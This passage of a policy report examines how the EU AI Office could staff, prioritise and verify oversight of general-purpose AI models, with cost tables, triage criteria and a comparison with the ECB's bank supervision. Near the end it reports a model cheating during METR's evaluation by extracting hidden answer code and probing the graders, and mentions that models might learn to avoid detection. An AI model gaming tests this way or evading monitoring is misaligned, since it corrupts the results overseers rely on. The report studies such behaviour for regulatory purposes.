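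Without the method behind the figure of 160, it's hard to tell how large an increase it would be. If it covers only the AI Safety unit's work, it would be more than four times the current staff. If it also covers Regulation and Compliance, it would be a little more than double, and some of those people would work on other parts of the Act. The figure is separate from the total of about 160 staff that the whole office hoped to reach in 2025.

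Salaries would be a modest expense in either case. At €101,000 per person, expanding from 36 to 160 staff would cost about €12.5 million a year, and expanding from 71 to 160 would cost about €9 million. These estimates exclude computing, outside contractors and any rise in pay. Finding 90 to 120 qualified people looks harder than funding their salaries, because the office has taken so long to fill its existing vacancies.

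### Days of work per model

Dividing the staff's total working days by the number of models is a simple way to compare staff with caseload. If each person works 220 days a year, 36 people provide 7,920 days and 160 people provide 35,200.

| Models | What the count covers | Days per model with 36 staff | Days per model with 160 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Epoch AI's worldwide list, mid-2025 | 240 | 1,067 |
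| 32 | Open to enforcement in the EU, end of 2026 | 248 | 1,100 |
| 92 | Open to enforcement in the EU, end of 2027 | 86 | 383 |
| 130 | Open to enforcement in the EU, end of 2028 | 61 | 271 |
| 165 | Median forecast worldwide, end of 2028 | 48 | 213 |

The three EU counts are rough estimates, made by applying the same corrections as before to Kumar and Manning's median forecast. With 36 staff, the time available per model falls by almost two-thirds during 2027. Much of the fall occurs because the older models all join the caseload on one day in August.

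These averages are too high because they treat every post in the unit as a full-time evaluator. The unit also needs managers, lawyers and administrators, and its technical staff spend part of their time on guidelines, meetings and the Code of Practice. Suppose that two-thirds of the 36 are technical staff and that they spend half their time on individual models. That leaves 2,640 days a year, which is 80 per model for 33 models and 16 for 165. Both fractions are assumptions, but the average for 33 models would return to 240 only if all 36 staff spent all their time on individual models.

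The averages also treat every model alike, which probably makes the future look worse than it will be. A model needs the most attention around its release. A two-year-old model with no reported incidents might need a few days a year, or none. If the 7,920 days were divided among new models only (32 in 2026 and 48 in 2028, in the median forecast), each would get 248 days in 2026 and 165 in 2028, a fall of a third.

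Some of the work depends on the number of companies rather than the number of models. Divided among the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, 7,920 days would be 660 each. If the AI Office mostly supervised companies, and their number stayed the same, it could handle many more models with few extra people.

The answer depends more on the choice between these measures than on whether Pour Demain's 160 covers one unit or two. The following table shows how many people the AI Safety unit would need at the end of 2028 to spend as much time on each case as 36 people could at the end of 2026.

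| What the work depends on | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of providers, if it stays at 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| New models that year, worldwide | 32 | 48 | 54 |
| All models ever released, worldwide | 77 | 165 | 77 |
| Models open to enforcement in the EU | 32 | 130 | 146 |

The estimate in the last row is probably too high. Most of its growth comes from models already in use, and the older ones need a one-off document check in 2027 rather than equal attention every year. The estimate in the first row is too low, because someone has to read a separate risk assessment for each model. Between 54 and 77 people seems a sensible minimum for 2028, with temporary help in the second half of 2027.

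If half of the roughly 40 posts due in 2027 went to the AI Safety unit and nobody left, the unit would have about 56 people. That would just reach the bottom of this range, but only if the recruits worked on models. The Commission originally requested these posts for work on AI systems.

The calculation also assumes that the work per model stays constant. It may grow, since a model that can act on its own for hours takes longer to test than one that answers questions. Outside contractors and the Scientific Panel could take over some of the testing, though staff would have to manage them. The office could resolve much of this uncertainty within a year by recording the hours it spends on each provider, new release and older model.

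### Other bodies with similar work

**The UK AI Security Institute**, a government body that tests advanced models, is the most common comparison. According to Transformer, it had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Its technical staff alone outnumber the entire staff of the AI Office's two enforcement units. The staff figures are more than a year old and may be out of date.

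The UK institute began with £100 million, while the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, put the AI Office's funding at €46.5 million. Both figures date from 2025 or earlier and may cover different periods, so the comparison is rough. The UK institute can also pay more than ordinary civil service posts do, and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.

The institute doesn't enforce a law like the AI Act, though. It can choose its research topics and concentrate on a few models, while the AI Office has to process notifications, protect confidential documents and make decisions that would survive a challenge in court. An AI Office with 250 people would therefore do less testing than the UK institute does with the same number. But the AI Office can demand information and access under threat of a fine, so its staff should need less time to persuade developers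 to cooperate.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the US Commerce Department, receives $10 million a year. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), this is about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, which implies a UK figure of roughly $80 million a year. The US centre has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months, and it has stopped publishing its research. It assesses models but doesn't enforce binding rules on their developers, so the AI Office's larger budget is little reassurance that its own funding is adequate.

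**The Commission's Digital Services Act team** supervises very large online platforms and search engines. It may be the fairest comparison, because it enforces binding rules on large foreign companies and recruits under the same pay scales and citizenship rule as the AI Office. Christoph writes that it had a larger staff than the AI Office and experience from years of competition cases, but he gives no headcount. Unlike AI providers, platforms pay supervisory fees towards the team's costs.

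The team opened its first formal proceedings, against X, within months of the rules taking effect, and later others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, even with the larger staff.

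## Choosing which models to examine first

Triage means deciding which models get a close examination, which get a light check and which get neither for now. The AI Office needs triage because examining even one model properly takes a lot of work. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, and lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. Two people spending 20 days on each risk would take 160 person-days, and reading the documents and writing up the results might bring the total to 200.

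Under the earlier assumptions, the AI Safety unit has about 2,640 days of technical work a year to spend on individual models. Eight close examinations would take 1,600 of those days. Light checks of the other 24 models open to enforcement at the end of 2026 would take 360 more, at 15 days each, leaving 680 for incidents and surprises. With the same staff and 130 models at the end of 2028, the office could still do eight close examinations and, if it kept 400 days in reserve, 42 light checks. The remaining 80 models would get no attention that year.

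### How much freedom the office has

Because evaluations are optional, the AI Office can decide the order in which it examines models. The European Commission (2025) promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" in its guidelines. That approach is compatible with triage but doesn't specify which model to examine first.

Under the guidelines, the Commission will focus on whether signatories of the Code of Practice keep to it, and may treat their commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. Providers that have not signed can, for instance, submit a gap analysis that compares their measures with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission's reason is that it will know less about how these companies comply, not that their models are more dangerous.

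Signing the code of practice doesn't prove compliance. Until August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the office would treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, but that period is over.

Tech Policy Press lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code of Practice. Meta hasn't signed, and X signed only the safety and security chapter. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses only that chapter's benefits, so X should still count as a signatory on systemic risk.

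Whether a company has signed the Code is a poor basis for choosing which models to examine first. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which developed most of the models on Epoch AI's list, have all signed. If the office examined non-signatories first, it would spend much of its time on Meta before reaching many of the most capable models. Christoph argues that visibly treating signatories and non-signatories differently would give other companies a reason to sign, and that Meta would have to choose between the Code and heavier scrutiny. He is probably right about the incentive.

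Whether a company has signed the Code of Practice is more useful for deciding how to begin an examination than for deciding which models to examine first. Staff can start from a signatory's Model Report and check whether the company did what it describes, but they will often need to request information from a non-signatory before they know what to check.

The guidelines also promise "particular consideration" to companies that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025. This justifies patience with a newcomer's paperwork but not skipping its model, since the office knows least about how newcomers manage risk.

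### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

Signatories can skip some of the Code's commitments for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. They compare the two models one risk at a time, so a model could qualify for CBRN risks but not for cyber offence.

Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for the reference model:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025. Alternatively, it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has its Model Report.
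2. The signatory has enough insight into the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models. It also assumes it for other models if the signatory has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

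1. The signatory doesn't foresee any materially different scenario in which the model could cause the harm in question.
2. The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. There are no known differences in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think that it has increased.

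The signatory has to allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in its Model Report. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the Code, words the last two conditions slightly differently. For example, it specifies benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities. Anyone checking a provider's claim should use the July 2025 PDF.

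The rule lightens four commitments:

| Commitment | Usual requirement | If the model qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| External testing before release | Independent evaluators test the model | No external test for that risk |
| External access after release | Evaluators get free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | No such access for that risk |
| Regular updates | A new Model Report every six months for the provider's most capable models | No six-monthly update, if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
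| Publication | A public summary of the Model Report, where necessary | No public summary |

The provider must still send a Model Report, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents.

For triage, a well-supported claim is a good reason to give a model a light check. A member of staff can read the justification in a few days, while testing the model again would take months. But the first condition for reference models is weaker than it looks, because a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it under the Code, and nearly every model on Epoch AI's list is that old.

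Providers might also be able to chain comparisons. Suppose model B qualifies by comparison with A, and the provider then uses B as the reference for C. The Code is unclear on whether B, which skipped external testing, has completed the "full" assessment that a reference model needs. If it has, small increases could accumulate without an outside test; five gains of 2 percent, for example, add up to about 10 percent. The office can prevent this by asking providers to compare each new model with the last one that external evaluators tested.

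A reference model can also lose its status, for instance after an incident shows that its risks weren't acceptable. The signatory then has six months to find another reference for each dependent model, or to complete the work it skipped. The AI Office should therefore record which models depend on each reference, and move all of them up the list on the same day that the reference loses its status.

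### A procedure for sorting models

The Code doesn't include a triage procedure, but it does include a list of factors that can give rise to systemic risk. Apart from a model's capabilities, these include the way the provider releases it, how easily attackers can remove its safeguards, how easily they can steal it, and how many businesses and people use it. The office could build a procedure from them:

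1. **Sort the models by capability.** It's better to do this separately for each of the four specified risks, because a model can be excellent at finding software vulnerabilities and mediocre at biology.
2. **Adjust the order** for reach, open or closed weights, security, incident record and the quality of the provider's safety work.
3. **Assign each model** to close examination, a light check or none for now.
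4. **Sort again** after a major release or a serious incident, and at fixed intervals in any case.

| Criterion | What raises a model's priority | Where the office can look |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Results close to the best on any specified risk | Model Reports, public benchmarks, the Scientific Panel |
| Reach | Many users in the EU, including users of other companies' products | Information requests |
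| Weights | A public download, or a plan for one | Notifications and talks with the provider |
| Security | Weak protection of a model worth stealing | Model Reports |
| Incidents | Serious incidents, near misses or late reports | Incident reports, complaints, the press |
| Safety work | Missing tests, vague justifications, no external evaluator | The provider's safety framework and Model Reports |

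In a close examination, the office would question the provider, request documents and arrange tests of the model. In a light check, it would read the Model Report (or a non-signatory's equivalent), check any "similarly safe or safer" claim and ask follow-up questions. A model in the bottom group would stay on the office's list, and its provider would still have all its legal duties, but staff would act only in response to an incident report, a complaint or an alert.

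The last criterion in the table needs care because a signatory can have two different reasons for not using an external evaluator. Its model may qualify as similarly safe or safer, or the signatory may have failed to find a qualified evaluator. A leading model in the second situation has had no independent test, so the AI Office should examine it sooner.

The office can take most of its triggers for re-sorting models from the Code. Signatories must update a Model Report if a model's capabilities change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power when answering. They must also do so if the model's use changes materially, if it or a similar model is involved in a serious incident or near miss, or if better test methods cast doubt on the old results. It would also be useful to re-sort when a competitor's release changes which models are the most advanced,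 or when a provider decides to publish a model's weights.

Incident reports should arrive quickly enough to help the AI Office choose which models to examine first. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights. Tech Policy Press reported that in July 2026 an AI agent powered by two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An incident like this is a reason to re-examine the models involved and other companies' models with similar abilities.

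However, if each incident report moves a model up the list, a company that looks hard for problems and reports them promptly will get more scrutiny than one that doesn't look. Samwald and colleagues note that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The office could therefore give more weight to how severe an incident was and how the company handled it than to the number of reports.

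The office would also benefit from examining one or two models a year, picked at random from the bottom group. Serious problems in those models would suggest that the criteria are wrong, which the office is unlikely to discover any other way.

### Which providers and which risks

The main public dispute about the office's priorities began around the time it gained its enforcement powers. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the nonprofit SaferAI, told Tech Policy Press that the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers developing the most capable models. She wanted it to start early instead of waiting for a major incident, because she expected the first three to six months to shape its enforcement for years. She suggested cyber risks as a possible starting point, but warned against ignoring biological and loss-of-control risks just because there had been no visible "warning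 shot".

Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said the Commission must resist the temptation to spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, according to *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a news report by the Swedish outlet Dagens PS. She wants the Commission to consider the whole range of risks and not set its priorities by the headlines. The headlines that summer were about the OpenAI agent and Anthropic's Mythos model, whose cyber abilities had led to US export restrictions.

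Much of the disagreement arises because Touzet is mostly discussing which companies to examine, while Lázaro Cabrera is mostly discussing which risks to test for. The office could examine only five companies and still test their models for manipulation and discrimination as well as hacking.

They do conflict over harms that depend more on a model's popularity than on its abilities. An older chatbot with 100 million users might manipulate or mislead more people than the most capable model, and a supervisor who looked only at the leading developers could miss that harm.

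The drafters' understanding of the law gives Touzet's position good support. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, the Code's chairs say they wrote the safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They asked the European Commission to issue enforcement priorities stating that these duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The Commission similarly describes the chapter as relevant to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models".

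Lázaro Cabrera can point to the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a link to high-impact capabilities but also mentions a model's reach and its effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code also tells signatories to consider privacy, discrimination, child sexual abuse material and democratic processes when they identify risks. Unlike the four specified risks, these get a full assessment only if the provider decides they are systemic. Providers have little incentive to add risks to their own lists, so if the office doesn't check these decisions, probably nobody will.

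Touzet therefore has the better argument about which companies to examine, and Lázaro Cabrera about what to ask them. The office could compromise by covering all four specified risks in every close examination, plus one risk that the provider chose to leave out. The fifth risk would take two people 20 days, raising the staff time for each examination from 200 days to 240. The 1,600 days set aside for close examinations would then cover six models instead of eight. That's a real loss, but it seems worth accepting at first, since the office has few other ways to learn whether providers are right to leave out the risks they do.

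### Open weights and trailing models

The best reason to watch some trailing models closely is that their developers publish the weights, the learned parameters, so anyone can download and run the models. A recall order wouldn't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards with some further training, and the original developer can't see this or block the people who do it.

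Examining the leading closed models in detail also gives the office early warning about open-weight ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about four months. If the office found a dangerous capability in a leading closed model in January, it should expect a downloadable model with the same capability around May. That lag is an average and may not hold for every risk.

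The timing of Model Reports makes open-weight models harder to supervise. A signatory has to provide its report by the time it places the model on the market. If the office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, with a shorter interim report in the meantime. This delay does little harm when the model is closed, because the signatory can still restrict access, but if the model is open, thousands of people might already have the weights by the time the office reads the detailed test results.

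The office therefore has to act before release. It should know about the model from the provider's notification. Signatories must finalise their safety framework at least two weeks before release and give the office access to it within five business days. The Commission encourages informal cooperation during training, and the Code's examples of safety measures include keeping the parameters private at first. The office could ask the developer of a very capable open model to offer it only through an API for the first few months, but it would need its formal powers to require this.

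But most open models don't need this treatment. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will generally choose the best model available, so another open model that is weaker than existing ones adds little danger. By similar reasoning, the Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. With a four-month lag between closed and open models, a leading closed model could qualify for this exemption only about four months after release.

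An open model deserves a close examination before release if it would be the most capable open model for a particular risk, even if it is well behind the best closed models. Other open models can have a light check, with some exceptions. For example, a small model that runs on a laptop may be more useful to a criminal than a more capable one that needs a room full of servers.

The case for watching closed trailing models is weaker. Their safeguards may be worse than those of leading models, but people who want to misuse a model can already download a better one, and the provider can still correct or withdraw its model. The main reason to watch them is how many people they reach, because weak safeguards also affect ordinary users.

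Some less advanced models could leave the systemic-risk category. If the Commission accepts a provider's argument that its model isn't among the most advanced, the extra duties end when the Commission informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from when the model met the compute threshold. Deciding well-founded cases quickly would save the office from sorting the same models repeatedly.

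### How the European Central Bank sorts banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) also has far more institutions to supervise than it could examine closely. According to its *Significance Assessment* (2025), the ECB directly supervises 112 "significant" institutions as of January 2026, about 5 percent of the total. The other 2,139 are "less significant". A banking group counts as one institution, and the 112 groups contain 820 separate entities. The AI Office could similarly treat a provider's models as one case if they share safety work.

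A bank needs only one of several grounds to count as significant:

- it has more than €30 billion in assets;
- it is important to a national economy, for instance because its assets exceed both €5 billion and 20 percent of the country's GDP;
- it is one of the three most significant institutions in its country;
- the ECB has used its power to take over the bank's supervision.

The reason a bank counts as significant can change as it grows. Revolut's European holding company had been significant because the ECB used its power to take over supervision, but in 2025 it qualified through its importance to Lithuania's economy.

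Banks can also change category. The ECB reviews every bank's status once a year, and again after events such as a merger (ECB, *List of supervised banks*). For example, it took over direct supervision of CREDITAS B.V. on 11 June 2026, after the company bought controlling stakes in a Maltese banking group (ECB, *Changes to the list of significant supervised entities from last update*, 2026). The ECB also has a middle category for some less significant banks, which it marks as "high-impact".

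The AI Office could usefully copy the list of alternative grounds. A bank with €40 billion in assets is directly supervised however good its paperwork is, and a leading AI model should be too. The power to take over a bank's supervision is also worth copying, because no fixed list of criteria will cover every case.

The comparison doesn't hold for the banks in the lower category. National authorities supervise these banks day to day, while the ECB sets the framework and monitors the authorities' work, as The Brussels Times' *New ECB supervision head appointed amid shifting focus on smaller banks* reports. GPAI models have no national supervisors, so if the AI Office puts a model in its bottom group, no public authority is examining it.

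Models also change rank much faster than banks. In its 2025 annual review, the ECB didn't move any banks from one category to the other. Open-weight models are only about four months behind, so the AI Office would need to review its list at least every three months.

### Sorting four invented models

Suppose that the office has to choose among four models:

- **Aster** is the most capable model available. It is closed, widely used and well protected, and its provider's safety work is excellent.
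- **Birch** is the best open-weight model, about four months behind Aster. Its provider hasn't signed the Code and has published little about its tests.
- **Cedar** is a closed model from two years ago that powers a very popular chatbot. Its provider has reported two serious incidents involving vulnerable users.
- **Dune** is the first model from a small company. It is just above 10^25 FLOP and has few users, poor security and a thin Model Report.

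The office scores each model from 0 to 3 on the six criteria, and a higher score means more reason to examine it. Birch gets 0 for security because its weights are free to download, so theft is not a risk.

| Criterion | Aster | Birch | Cedar | Dune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reach | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Open weights | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak security | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Incidents | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
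| Weak safety work | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **6** | **9** | **8** | **7** |

Adding up the scores puts the most capable model last. The office can correct this by multiplying the criteria it considers most important, but every choice of multiplier has its own problem:

| Rule | Resulting order | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria equal | Birch 9, Cedar 8, Dune 7, Aster 6 | Good paperwork hides a very capable model |
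| Capability × 5 | Aster 18, Birch 17, Cedar 12, Dune 11 | Staff overlook harm from popular older models |
| Reach × 5 | Cedar 20, Aster 14, Birch 13, Dune 7 | New models wait until they have many users |
| Open weights × 5 | Birch 21, Cedar 8, Dune 7, Aster 6 | Weak open models rank above the best closed ones |
| Incidents × 5 | Cedar 16, Birch 9, Dune 7, Aster 6 | Staff react to past harm, and honest reporting attracts scrutiny |
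| Security and safety work × 3 | Dune 19, Birch 15, Cedar 12, Aster 8 | Staff spend months on a badly run company whose model can do little damage |

The ranking is quite sensitive to the weight given to capability. If the other five criteria each have a weight of 1, Aster overtakes Dune when capability's weight exceeds 1.5, Cedar when it exceeds 2 and Birch when it exceeds 4. Aster would therefore rank below Birch at a weight of 3.9 and above it at 4.1, and nobody could justify choosing one weight over the other to a provider or a court.

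A list of criteria like the ECB's, where meeting any one is enough, would be easier to defend. The office could examine a model closely if it is among the most capable in any specified risk area, if it is the most capable open model, if it has a very large number of EU users, or if staff give a written reason, such as a serious incident. The office would then use scores only to help order the models that qualify.

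Aster qualifies on the first ground and Birch on the second. Cedar qualifies because of its reach and incidents, but the office could limit the examination to manipulation and harm to vulnerable users, since Cedar is too far behind to add much to the other risks. Dune doesn't qualify, but it should have a light check because its provider is new. It could then move to the bottom group until something changes.

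This method also has a weakness, because many models might meet at least one ground, and the office would still have too many to examine first. If that happens, it can raise the threshold for users or capability, as long as it applies the same threshold to every provider.

The order within the top group also depends on release dates. If Birch's weights aren't public yet, the office should examine Birch first, even though Aster is more capable. Aster's provider can add safeguards or restrict access at any time, but the office loses most of its influence over Birch once the weights are released.

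## Relying on providers' own risk assessments

Most of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from its provider. If staff can closely examine only six or eight models a year, they have to judge the rest from documents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets deadlines for most of the documents that signatories send, while the AI Act sets the deadline for the notification.

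| Document | When the office should have it |
|---|---|
| Notification with compute estimate | Within two weeks of the provider knowing that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP |
| Safety framework | Final within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release; the office gets access within five business days |
| Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the office accepts an interim report |
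| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of final approval, and at least every six months for the provider's most capable models |
| First report of a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after the provider learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm |
| Later incident reports | At least every four weeks until the provider resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that |

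Several of these deadlines start when the company itself decides or discovers something. For instance, a provider has five business days to send the office an updated Model Report after its managers approve it, so slow approval delays the report without breaking the deadline.

### The compute estimate

Providers choose their own method of estimating training compute, within the 30 percent margin, and report the result to two significant figures. As an alternative to counting parameters and tokens, the European Commission suggests a formula based on hardware:

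compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each can perform 10^15 operations per second. The total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, which is above the threshold, but 9.8 × 10^24 at 38 percent, which is below it. Only the provider has the logs needed to determine the actual utilisation.

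Without visiting the provider, staff can calculate the total training compute both ways and ask about any large difference. They can also request usage logs or cloud computing bills. But a provider whose estimate is just under the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, so the office may never see the estimates that most need checking. It has to find these models itself, for example by looking for unlisted models with high benchmark scores.

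A provider that wants an exemption must submit actual or predicted benchmark results. The Commission won't accept the model's safeguards as grounds for an exemption, since a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. If the Commission grants the exemption, the provider must notify it again when the facts change substantially, so the Commission also relies on the provider to notice and report those changes.

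### The safety framework

A signatory's safety framework describes how the company assesses and limits systemic risk. For each of the four specified risks, the company defines capability levels, called "tiers", and says which safeguards each tier requires. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Apart from these requirements, the company decides where to set the tiers and how much risk is acceptable.

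OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a public report on three related models, shows the result of such a process. OpenAI treats all three as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below "High" in AI self-improvement. These tiers come from OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, so another company could put models with the same test results in different tiers.

Staff can check from a desk whether a framework is complete, compare its tiers with those of other companies, and read the list of changes in each new version. If a company raises a tier shortly before one of its models would have reached it, the office should ask why. The company must also estimate in its framework when it will reach its next tier, which could help the office plan its examinations.

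At least once a year, signatories must assess whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. The assessment must list any times they didn't. The Code requires them to send the office the framework and its updates, but doesn't expressly require them to send the assessment. For the work involved, the office would learn more from the assessment than from most other documents, so it could request one from every signatory each year.

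### The Model Report and later updates

In the Model Report, the signatory explains in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and states the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It also reports all relevant test results and how it ran and scored the tests. It may redact the AI Office's copy only if national security law requires it to.

The company decides whether the risks are acceptable. It may express them as a probability, a position on a grid or a word such as "moderate". AI Office staff can check the results against the tiers in the framework, and later check whether any of the stated conditions has come true. They can't tell from the report alone whether repeating the tests would give the same results.

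The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a fault affected 10 percent of a test's runs, five random samples would have a 59 percent chance of missing it (0.9^5), while 50 would have a 0.5 percent chance. The office may ask for more samples, and should do so for important tests. It would be better still for staff to choose which runs to sample, because otherwise the provider draws the samples.

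After release, the provider decides whether a change to the model or its use is material enough for an update. If it deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. AI Office staff can compare the updates with the provider's public announcements and ask about, for example, a new tool that the Model Report doesn't mention.

A provider can skip a six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed, or if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. When a provider skips an update because of an upcoming release, the office should record that reason and ask for the update if the release is delayed.

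### Incident reports

The first report on a serious incident covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. A root cause analysis can follow. Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to the incident is enough to require a report.

The provider still has to decide whether an event counts as a serious incident. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open, which gives providers some leeway. The Commission's guidelines narrow that leeway a little. Their definition includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself out of secure storage, and otherwise refers to the Act's definition for AI systems.

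Staff can compare incident reports with complaints, press coverage and reports from other companies, but this won't reveal an incident that nobody outside the provider noticed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU, which suggests it didn't yet have a full count.

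### Providers that have not signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. Meta, which refused to sign in July 2025 according to PPC Land, isn't one of them. ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco, which also have models on Epoch AI's list, haven't signed either, though they may not offer those models in the EU.

Meta has the same duties under the AI Act as OpenAI or Google. The main difference is how, and how soon, the AI Office learns what each company has done.

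| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Within two weeks | Within two weeks |
| Description of safety measures | Safety framework and Model Report, with set contents and dates | A report on its measures and why they are sufficient, with no set format |
| Serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days | "Without undue delay" |
| Information and access requests | Mostly about whether it follows the Code | Probably more of them, throughout the model's life |
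| Fines | Keeping its commitments may reduce them | No such reduction |

A non-signatory's documents will usually take longer to read, because staff first have to work out which measure corresponds to which duty. The gap analysis that the Commission suggests would give them much of this information. If Meta doesn't supply one, the office can ask its questions in the same order as the Code to get comparable answers.

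The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, found the "simple request for information" more complicated than its title suggests. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

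Formal information requests matter for signatories too. According to the European Commission, a signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time. It would keep its legal duties, but the office could no longer rely on the Code's deadlines and content requirements. Missing one of those deadlines also isn't necessarily a breach of the Act, but a company can be fined for ignoring a formal information request.

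### Why a test result needs an expert reader

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published its attempt to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time.

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also hid code in trial submissions to find out how METR's tests would judge its work. METR got very different results depending on how it scored these attempts:

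| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. The lowest would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks.

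Cheating attempts can be counted as failures, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, or as successes, because finding a flaw in the test also takes skill. Leaving the attempts out avoids that choice, but it removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

Suppose a provider's framework has a tier that begins at 40 hours. Sol would be below it under METR's standard method and above it under the other two. A Model Report that gave only the 11.3-hour figure would be accurate, and an official without experience of such tests might not question it. The Code requires the provider to explain how it scored each test, so the report should state the scoring rule, but the official has to know that the rule matters and ask for the result under the other rules.

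METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research weren't far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the outside evaluator relied partly on the provider's own figures. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

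A report that lists few problems could also mislead an official who takes it as a sign of safety. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection.

### The case for verifying what providers report

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that providers make choices like METR's scoring rule throughout their safety work. They decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when they have done enough testing. In their documents, they present these decisions as technical, so outsiders have little to challenge.

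Two of her examples come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. In tests of dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as successes because it would rather overestimate the model's abilities than miss one. It also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released the model anyway because it trusted Astra to behave as intended. In her third example, Anthropic denied the UK AI Security Institute early access to Mythos 5.1, then days later committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. She thinks all of these decisions may be defensible, but that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies happening to choose well.

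She proposes that the office publish a taxonomy of the steps at which developers make such value judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Providers would record what they decided at each step and why. The office could then see which companies were consistent outliers, without prescribing the decisions itself.

She overstates the Code's legal effect when she says that signing it creates a presumption of compliance. The Commission's guidelines reserve that presumption for harmonised standards, which don't exist yet. The Code also requires providers to explain their scoring and justify their criteria for acceptable risk, as she partly acknowledges. In her refusals example, OpenAI made a cautious choice and disclosed it.

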